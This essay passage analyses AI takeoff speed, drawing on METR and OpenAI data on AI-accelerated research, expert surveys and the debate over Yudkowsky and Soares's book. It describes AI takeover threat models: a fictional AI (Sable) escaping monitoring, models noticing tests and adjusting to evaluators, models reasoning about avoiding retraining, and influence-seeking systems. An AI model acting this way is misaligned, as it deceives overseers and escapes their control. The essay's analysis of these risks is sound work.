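Broader measures of capability do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work. Loss measures a model's immediate guess at the next piece of text, so it does not capture this difference.

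The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and looked at internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure across all developers was 1.4.

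METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But readers can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

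OpenAI has published figures from everyday work instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

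These are real jobs, so they are more relevant than most tests, but staff chose which ones to give to an agent. Staff may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may learn which tasks suit the agents, which would exaggerate it.

Naam (2026) uses the same figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the famous forecasts are far too high. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times as long as those Google reports. He adds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than forecast.

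Naam is probably right that people read too much into the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, whereas real research involves a lot of unwritten context. METR's *Notes* include a similar finding from March 2026, that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular test. But AI can do much worse on real work than on tests and still be improving quickly. A doubling of the success rate in seven months is fast, even from a low starting point.

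### A faster trend might not feed itself

An intelligence explosion requires AI's own work to keep accelerating progress, not just speed it up once. If AI doubles the speed of progress once, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed doubles again each year, they bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The two cases are identical in the first year, and there is roughly one year of data.

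Reinforcement learning had already sped up AI progress once. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared in 2024, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The gains were mainly in coding and mathematics, where developers had concentrated their training. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

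In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply had the same speedup as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If both doublings had applied to the whole frontier, frontier models would now be improving four times as fast as before, and they aren't. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first doubling, because the agents weren't good enough then.

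This is a strong objection to inferring self-improvement from the graph alone. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its claim that AI explains most of the acceleration now rests on evidence that nostalgebraist has not seen and so can't rebut.

If METR is right, the effect on researchers must be much bigger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Total progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half, and compute is growing no faster, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic research needs labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling its pace with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much, which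 she raises to about ten because good ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of twelve.

Cotra thinks this could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But if doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, doubling it again will take far more still, and the gains have to continue just to maintain the new pace.

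Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages and reassesses each in light of METR's findings. Better AI supplied much more research labour than he had expected. The extra labour sped up research without hitting a chip shortage, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still come later. The last stage, from research to better AI, looks a little stronger than before. Davidson now expects AI to automate its own research much sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

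He seems right to separate the two, because learning that an event is closer than expected doesn't establish how severe it will be.

### Has takeoff begun?

A takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human baseline, but there is no agreed way to tell when that happens. Even on METR's software tasks alone, the start date depends on how long a task an AI must complete with a 50% success rate to count as reaching the baseline.

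| Length of task for a professional | A model that qualifies | Released | Time since, in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 31 months |
| 2 hours | o3 | April 2025 | 20 months |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 months |
| 1 month | None measured | – | – |

There is still no strong superintelligence. If any of the first three models was human-level, the forecast of a fast takeoff (minutes to days) was wrong for that starting point, but a moderate takeoff (months to years) or one lasting decades is still possible. If none of the three was human-level, neither the fast nor the moderate forecast has been tested.

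Every row is compatible with Bostrom's actual conclusion that a fast or medium takeoff was more likely than a slow one. His forecast about the village idiot is even harder to refute, since it could not be proved wrong for decades.

Skill at software is a poor measure of whether AI has reached the human baseline. Bostrom defined that baseline by a representative adult, and most adults can't program, so by his standard AI passed people at software long ago. But most adults can also learn an unfamiliar job over several months, remember what their manager told them months earlier, and notice when a plan is pointless. AI is still uneven at tasks like these.

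The length of a takeoff therefore depends on whether it starts when AI matches people on average or when it matches them at everything. Suppose AI passes a typical adult at most intellectual work in 2025 and at the last remaining kind in 2030, and strong superintelligence arrives in 2031. The takeoff would last six years by the first standard and one year by the second. If the last weakness had also been holding back AI research, the takeoff might last only weeks by the second standard.

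A stricter baseline makes a takeoff more likely to count as fast, because the machine is already far better than people at nearly everything when the measurement starts. Someone who chose the baseline afterwards could defend almost any forecast.

Crossover, when AI does most of the work of improving itself, may be a more useful marker. As a crude estimate from METR's figures, if progress at Anthropic runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI explains 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38% of current progress. With the same 80% share, AI would account for more than half once progress passed about 2.7 times the old rate, which is still within METR's interval. This estimate treats human and AI work as separable, though each would achieve much less without the other. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most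 important parts of model training. So Anthropic is probably short of crossover, but perhaps not by much.

### Observations that would change the odds

Several of these questions should become easier to answer in the next two years. The thresholds below are judgement calls, set outside the range of uncertainty in today's figures.

| What to check | Result that favours a faster takeoff | Result that favours a slower one |
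|---|---|---|
| Largest step between record-holders on Epoch AI's index, to the end of 2028 | 15 points or more, about a year's progress at the 2025 pace | Never more than 5 points |
| Time to train a better frontier model from scratch | Under a week | Still months at the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic's pace in 2027, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | At least 4 times, with training compute growing no faster than before | 2 times or less |
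| Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2027, on the same test set | 0.15 or more | Less than 0.05 |
| OpenAI's agents on the same mix of two- to four-hour research tasks, October 2027 | At least 90% completed unaided | Less than 60% |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR staff judge useful, by the end of 2027 | At least half | Still almost none |

The first two rows are the most relevant to a takeoff of minutes to days. So far AI has shown neither a step that large nor generations that short. Good results on the other four would mainly raise the probability of a takeoff lasting months to years. Bad results on all four would make decades more plausible, especially if progress slowed even as computing power kept growing.

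A model could also take a large step on the index because its developer trained it for the tests. The first row should count only if the model does as well on new tests written after its release.

None of this fixes the starting date, so people who want to score the forecasts should choose how to set it before they know the outcome. They could, for example, draw 100 desk jobs at random and have independent judges compare an AI's work over a month with a typical employee's. The starting date would be when the AI did at least as well in more than half of the jobs. If strong superintelligence followed within a week, the fast forecast would be right. If it hadn't followed within ten years, that would be strong evidence against the moderate forecast.

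## What probabilities have people given these premises?

AI researchers have answered survey questions about takeoff speed at least four times since 2012, and a few forecasters have published their own estimates. Nearly all of these estimates are about speed, and very few people have given a probability that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to assume that AI could already do most human professions, and to give the probability that within 2 years and within 30 years there would be machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) describes the survey, which Bostrom also cites in *Superintelligence*. The table shows the median answers.

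| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. The 75% figure depends heavily on answers from the artificial general intelligence group, whose members had chosen to work on the idea. The most-cited authors were much less sure, though only 29 of them replied. Bostrom considered a quick transition more likely than the experts did.

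The median also hides some very confident people. The mean answer for two years was 19%, nearly double the median.

Katja Grace and others put similar questions to machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Scott Alexander reported on his former blog, Slate Star Codex, that 352 of 1,634 people replied in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies to the 2023 survey, a rate of 15%. But each person got only some of the questions, and 281 people answered the one about superintelligence within two years.

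The starting point in these surveys was machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom used. The median probability that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point was 10% in all three surveys. The median probability for within thirty years was 50% in the 2016 survey and 60% in the later two.

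This stability is odd, because between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the date by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of reaching the starting point moved from 2060 to 2047. Perhaps they thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence about when takeoff would start but not about how long it would last. Or perhaps people write 10% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

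### An even chance of what?

The same surveys seem to show much stronger support for an intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was "about even chance" (41–60%) every time. Answers varied widely. In 2022, 20% of respondents put the probability at 20% or less, and 33% put it above 60%.

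Scott Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex that the 2016 survey results seemed to conflict. About 40% of researchers thought the intelligence explosion argument was more likely right than wrong, but the median estimate for the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of human-level AI was only 10%. Alexander wondered whether some of the researchers knew what "intelligence explosion" meant.

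A simpler explanation is the word "could" in the question. Someone can be 90% sure that a feedback loop could have this effect and still think it probably won't. The question is more about what is possible than what will happen, although Grace and colleagues caption the answers as the likelihood that progress becomes ten times faster. The argument also assumes that AI is already doing nearly all the research, whereas the period in the two-year question starts when machines are able to do the work. The surveyors had told respondents to ignore whether anyone was using them.

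A separate question did ask respondents to forecast technological progress. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that it would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years of the starting point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Both figures were also the same in all three surveys.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on forecasts. In 2023, the collective forecast reached 50% in 2047 when the surveyors asked about machines doing every *task*, but not until 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*. The answer format also mattered. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for tasks 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who gave years for fixed probabilities. The takeoff questions all used fixed years, so if the effect carries over, the other format would have produced forecasts of a faster takeoff, though nobody knows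 which format is more accurate.

Experts' record on AI progress is another reason for caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would reach 33% accuracy on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The experts underestimated progress before takeoff, which doesn't prove that they also underestimate the speed of takeoff.

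### Forecasts from models and individuals

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit co-founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed takeoff forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

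Once AI has automated coding, the speed of the model's takeoff depends heavily on "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. In the median case, better taste alone isn't enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. (Forethought's model, by Davidson and Houlden, relies mainly on trends in software efficiency instead.)

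With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. These adjustments are reasonable, but 17 of the 60 percentage points come from his judgement rather than the model, and many of the model's parameters are also guesses.

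The project's forecasts have changed several times. Its April 2025 model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted a faster takeoff. The December model gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the April model's median. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland gave a median of two years for takeoff and an 80% chance that it would take less than about ten.

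In August 2026, the forecasters also began to account for the time needed to train a new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland made a smaller change in the other direction by assuming that AI's research taste would improve slightly faster. The expected start of takeoff had already moved closer in April, when AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

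The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, but the group would like governments to slow it down. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios for *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that under its plan the development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. A ten-year takeoff under that plan would not count against the forecasts.

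METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also predicts very fast progress, using a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. However, it forecasts progress by a calendar date, not the time between two levels of AI.

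Christiano's best-known estimate, from late 2021, was about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years. He gave 10% to 20% to the more abrupt takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines. The Olympiad result should have raised his 30% estimate since then.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander makes forecasts that start from the point when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks there is an even chance that AI will be smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of that point. His median is ten years from the same point for AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it had its own labs and factories.

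### The numbers side by side

Survey figures in the table are medians. Where a row has several time spans, the probabilities are in the same order.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | Greatly surpasses every person in most professions | 2; 30 years | 10%; 75% |
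| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | Same | Same | 2; 30 years | 5%; 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Vastly better or vastly cheaper at all professions | 2; 30 years | 10%; 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022, and Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same | Same | 2; 30 years | 10%; 60% |
| All three of these surveys | Same | Technology improves dramatically faster | 2; 30 years | 20%; 80% |
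| Christiano, 2021 | None | World output doubles in 1 year, with no earlier 4-year doubling | No limit | About 30% |
| Lifland in AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI can replace a company's coders | Superintelligence at cognitive tasks | 1; 3 years | 30%; 60% |
| Lifland in AXRP, 2026 | Same | Same | 2; about 10 years | 50%; 80% |
| Alexander in Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1; 4; 10 years | 25%; 50%; 75% |
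| Alexander, same page | Same | Could produce a century of technology in a year | 2; 10; 50 years | 25%; 50%; 75% |
| Alexander, same page | Same | People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3; 10; 50 years | 25%; 50%; 75% |
| Hanson, 2008 | A nearly powerless hand-coded AI | Overwhelming power, without warning | Sudden | Under 1% |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | A soft takeoff | One project or AI can dominate the world | No limit | At least 30%, before his correction |
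| Christiano, 2021 | None | A singleton stops growth before output doubles in 4 years | No limit | Roughly 10–20% |

The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question, such as those from the three AI Impacts surveys. Lifland's two rows are also consistent with each other, since a median of two years allows a 60% chance of less than three years.

The 10% figures in the first and third rows are not directly comparable, because the later surveys start from a more capable machine and also require more of it at the end. However, a machine can also meet the final requirement by being "vastly cheaper" than humans. For example, a machine that matched the best human accountant at a thousandth of the price would meet the requirement for accountancy without being any smarter.

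Lifland seems to expect a much faster takeoff than the median surveyed researcher, though their definitions differ. Lifland gives a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year. The automated coder would presumably arrive before AI that can do every task, so by Lifland's estimate, the chance of getting from that later AI to superintelligence within two years should be at least 30%. The median researcher said 10%. Part of the gap may come from physical work, which the surveys include and Lifland's definition of superintelligence does not.

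None of the rows gives a probability for a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, lasting minutes to days. Müller and Bostrom say that experts gave a low probability to a "fast takeoff", but the period in question was two years, which is moderate on the scale in Bostrom's book. The median respondent's 10% is only an upper limit on their probability of a takeoff lasting days, because they could have put almost all of it on the second year.

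Subtracting one published median date from another can also be a misleading way to estimate the length of a takeoff. Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at everything were about three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that there are three equally likely futures. In the first, the coder arrives in 2028 and expert-level AI in 2029. In the second, they arrive in 2032 and 2042, and in the third, in 2036 and 2037. The median dates are 2032 and 2037, five years apart, but the waits are one, ten and one years, so the median wait is one year.

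Figures from forecasting platforms are easy to misread in similar ways. AI Futures Project cites a combination of Metaculus and Manifold questions that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That forecast concerns when a takeoff starts, not how long it lasts. Metaculus has a separate question on the time from "weak AGI" to superintelligence. One AI safety researcher, asked for his median on it, declined to give one because the answer might depend on the exact definitions.

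A percentage from an expert panel may not be a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out in 2025.

Some sceptics give no number. Thorstad, for example, recommends "very low credence" in the singularity hypothesis. That could mean 5%, which is close to what the most-cited authors gave in 2013, or 0.01%, which is about 500 times lower.

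### The missing forecast of decisive advantage

Müller and Bostrom's survey and the published results of the three later surveys don't include a probability that one project will be able to dominate the world. The few individual estimates are for somewhat different events. Hanson's figure is for a sudden takeoff and a takeover together, so it is little help in estimating the chance of a decisive advantage after a slower takeoff. Kokotajlo's 30% is the closest match, but he gave it before his correction. Christiano's figure is for a singleton, which could also come about by treaty. He mentioned it in passing and gave similar probabilities to several other strange outcomes.

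Alexander's "point of no return" is the closest thing to a recent estimate. He puts the median at ten years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and calls the figure a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine some of his other estimates. An AI with a decisive advantage would have passed this point. Thousands of separate AIs that ran most of the economy would also have passed it, even if none could defeat the rest. The point might never come if a government or company had the decisive advantage and kept control of its AI.

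Estimates of takeoff speed can't substitute for estimates of the chance that somebody gains a decisive advantage. Suppose two people accept Lifland's 30% for a takeoff of less than a year. The first thinks a takeoff that fast would give somebody a decisive advantage 90% of the time, and a slower one 40% of the time, for a total of 55%. The second puts those figures at 30% and 5%, for a total of about 13%, less than a quarter of the first person's estimate.

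Part of the difficulty is that judges can't easily tell whether an unused advantage was decisive, as with the American atomic monopoly. A better question would be whether, within five years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a single government, company or AI will have disarmed or taken control of every rival nuclear power. This would miss any advantage that its holder chose not to use, so the answer would tend to understate the chance of a decisive advantage. But forecasters could give it a probability, and judges could usually tell whether it had happened.

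Until people answer questions like this one, Bostrom's "probably" on page 95 can't be scored as a forecast of decisive strategic advantage, and there is no body of expert opinion to compare it with. Readers can still find his reasons persuasive, but the surveys on takeoff speed aren't evidence for this part of his argument.

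## Does gradual progress weaken the whole argument or only this premise?

Let f be the chance of a fast takeoff, a the probability of catastrophe if the takeoff is fast, and b the probability if it isn't. Then

P(catastrophe) = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Someone who comes to doubt a fast takeoff lowers *f*, and how far the total then falls depends on *b*. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and *a* is fixed at 0.5.

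| Risk without a fast takeoff (b) | Total if f = 0.6 | Total if f = 0.2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

If a fast takeoff becomes less likely, the overall risk falls by the drop in that probability multiplied by the difference between the risk from a fast takeoff and the risk from a gradual one. Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff is nearly as dangerous as a fast one can therefore come to expect gradual progress without lowering their estimate of the risk by much. Most of the disagreement is about how dangerous a gradual takeoff would be.

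The same person could hold both values of b for takeoffs of different lengths, since Bostrom's scale counts both a two-year takeoff and a fifty-year takeoff as "not fast". Suppose the risk is 0.5 for a takeoff of days, 0.4 for one of a few years, and 0.1 for one of several decades. Moving 40 percentage points of probability from days to years lowers the total risk by 0.04, while moving them from days to decades lowers it by 0.16. The record since 2020 is some evidence against a takeoff of days and very little evidence for one of decades, so on these numbers it lowers the estimated risk by only a small part.

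It is also hard to change f without changing anything else. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on LessWrong, traces disagreements about both speed and doom to a single question, whether the danger will come from language models or from a different kind of AI. Someone who thinks it will come from language models has reason to expect a slower takeoff, which lowers f, and to think that safety research on today's models will still apply, which lowers b.

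### What a fast takeoff was holding up

The early writers used fast takeoff to argue that people would get no warning, that one system would end up dominant, that a few people who prepared early could make an unusually large difference, and that nobody would get a second try at giving the AI the right goals.

Gradual progress most weakens the claim that there would be little or no warning, because weaker systems would misbehave first, where people can see them. It is less certain that people would learn the right lesson. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. People can also see a warning and fail to act on it.

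One system is less likely to dominate without a fast takeoff, though a small lead could still be enough in some circumstances.

Early preparation loses much of its special value if a takeoff lasts years. Very few people were working on the problem in 2014, and in a slow takeoff later researchers will have more money and real systems to study, so they will probably do most of the useful work. This weakens the reason Bostrom's first readers had to change careers immediately. It doesn't make the danger itself smaller, and a few kinds of preparation, such as treaties, take years however fast AI advances.

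That leaves the claim about a single try, which is where most of the recent argument has been.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book about superintelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that the book hardly mentions how AI would become superintelligent so quickly. In the first version of the review, she called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". She also argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get superintelligence right.

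Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about recursive self-improvement since its earliest days, but said he had learned from the book that the core argument doesn't depend on it. In the book's story, an AI called Sable takes over the world. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the story so that Sable can't improve itself much, and doesn't become vastly superintelligent, until after humanity has lost control.

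He then went through the book's main claims: superintelligence is possible, its makers will not understand its mind, training will not reliably make it nice, and almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power. None of these depends on how quickly AI improves, although Harms conceded that with slow progress people might learn to align AI before it became dangerous. He also objected to treating "continuous" as the opposite of "explosive". *AI 2027* forecast an intelligence explosion by extending fairly smooth trends.

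In her reply to Harms, Collier accepted part of this, saying she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. Her revised claim is that Sable's story makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. By morning it has learned to modify itself, started thinking in concepts that the company's monitoring tools can't interpret, and made a plan to escape.

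Another participant thought Collier had misread the book, which points out that models were already thinking about how to avoid retraining in 2024. Sable has the same idea and is the first to be clever enough to carry it out. The participant compared the engineering advances behind Sable to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and called the story somewhat weirder than current trends suggest, but not magic. A third participant offered a repaired version of Collier's point: whatever the details, the story has a sudden jump in capability that also breaks the tools for overseeing it. (The same participant thought an update could break those tools without making the AI any smarter.)

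Harms seems to be right about the intelligence explosion, since Sable wins without one. But the crucial change in Sable's story happens in one night, so the story is a poor way to persuade anyone that speed is unimportant.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, states that a fast takeoff is "decently likely" but doesn't affect the outcome. On this account, the argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. It treats a possible fast takeoff mainly as a reason to act early. Human ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the trip, so anyone who had waited until the halfway point to act would have had very little time left.

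The argument must require more than this. An AI that surpasses people is dangerous if its goals are bad and nobody has fixed them, and slower progress gives people more time to work on the fix. To keep b as high as a, Yudkowsky and Soares also need alignment to be so hard that the extra years don't help. Harms thinks Yudkowsky's real view is that today's safety research is relevant but nowhere near sufficient, and that humanity would still fail with a decade of smooth progress. That may be true, but it is a forecast about safety research and needs its own evidence.

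Collier and Harms disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Collier says she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She objects to the certainty. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares put both a and b at 0.95, and a critic persuades them that b is really 0.4 and f is 0.2. The total probability of doom would fall from 0.95 to 0.51, which is too low to support the book's title but high enough that most of its policy advice would still be worth discussing.

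### Is there still only one try?

Harms argues that people have only one shot at a problem when failure would kill everybody, no matter how familiar the problem is. If astronomers found a killer asteroid late, for example, people would have one chance to deflect it, even though they already know a lot about spacecraft.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, makes the same point using the history of engineering. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another one. A mistake had destroyed the engineers' means of correcting mistakes, and Yudkowsky thinks the plan of having many AIs police each other has the same weakness. He says the argument doesn't assume an instant takeover or a single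 AI.

He also argues that experience with weak systems is a biased sample, because it comes only from situations where failure is survivable. Lending somebody ten dollars is a bad test of whether to trust them with a billion, since a clever thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try too, because a drinker who is poisoned won't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poisoned water is so rare. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions that were less dangerous and similar enough. So having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. To show that failure is likely, one also has to show that practice on weaker AIs won't carry over.

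One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability* made a similar complaint, arguing that the disagreement must be about how much carries over and that the essay offers no way to estimate this. Another reader compared the argument to an exchange in which a painter asks whether the month's sales will cover the rent and is told that she underrates the importance of sales.

Some invented numbers show why estimates differ so much. Suppose twelve relevant things change between the last AI that couldn't take over and the first that could, and that the safeguards have a 95% chance of surviving each change. If any one failure leads to a takeover, the chance of avoiding one is 54%. Now suppose there are three independent safeguards, each with a 30% chance of failing, and that a takeover succeeds only if all three fail. The chance of avoiding a takeover is then more than 97%. Optimists tend to assume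 the second case. Pessimists answer that the three safeguards would not be independent, for example because the company built all three monitors from the same model and the same trick fools them all.

Some critics reject the idea of a single test. They argue that without a fast takeoff, no single system would go from experimental product to ruler of the world. Companies release imperfect systems, watch them fail and fix the next version, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot tried to break up a journalist's marriage. One critic compared the transition to genetic engineering. If each generation of engineered people were slightly smarter than the last, they might gradually take over most positions of power, but there would be no first superhuman whose upbringing determined how things turned out.

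The usual answer is that even with gradual progress, there is a last moment at which people could take back control, and any faults left in the systems at that point are permanent. People might not even know when that moment had passed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual progress removes the need to fix the faults in time, but years of practice beforehand should still improve the odds of fixing them.

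Collier adds that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because the level needed depends on how well the world defends itself. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in stories like Sable's would need many slow experiments. If defences improve along with AI, the level needed for a takeover keeps rising. That is a reason to expect a lower b, provided people build the defences.

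The speed of progress also affects how much time people have between two dangers. AIs become able to take over at some level of capability, and they may start to want to at a different level. If the desire comes much earlier, developers can study it in systems too weak to succeed. If it comes much later, developers will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with safety research. The worst case is that both arrive together. If six doublings of capability separate the two dangers, people have a year and a half to use the gap at three months per doubling, but only six weeks at one week per doubling.

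So a should be higher than b even for people who believe in a single test. Yudkowsky has come close to granting this. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he said he wasn't claiming that any of the difficulties were impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. As an example, he said researchers used a complicated and fragile component in neural networks for decades before they found a very simple one that worked much better. A gradual takeoff gives people some of the years they would need to find simple solutions, and more chances to try them on systems that can't kill anyone.

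### Catastrophe without a fast takeoff

Carlsmith divides decisive strategic advantage over humanity into four kinds, and the early argument was mainly about one of them.

| Who could disempower humanity | What has to happen | Carlsmith's view of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| One AI by itself | That AI tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| A group of AIs that can coordinate | All of them try, together | Harder, but people could limit how the AIs communicate |
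| Many AIs, without coordinating, in a short period | All of them grab power at around the same time | Harder still |
| Many AIs, without coordinating, over a long period | All of them grab power eventually | Easier than for a short period, since people have time to respond |

The middle rows are a problem for the view that gradual progress is reassuring. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI that people can't understand might take another AI. The obvious way to stop one system from dominating is therefore to give a lot of power to other systems. That works only if those systems stay loyal, or at least fail at different times.

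Christiano has been the main defender of gradual progress, and he also wrote the best-known account of how it could go wrong, *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first of its two parts, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way how to help him decide whether he *should*. Police forces reduce reported crime, increasingly by hiding it, and companies raise their profits, increasingly by manipulating customers. People fix these problems for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. They may be getting richer the whole time, so there might never be a point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

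In the second part, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well because that is the best way to gain more influence. Once enough of the economy and the armed forces depends on AI, a war or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures. Systems that had been cooperating now do better by grabbing what they can, and people have no way to remove them.

Christiano called fast takeoff "a key risk factor" and said he was scared even if people had several years. In terms of the formula, he thought b was lower than a but still high enough to worry about. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he also said that one could drop almost any single factor from his account and some risk would remain.

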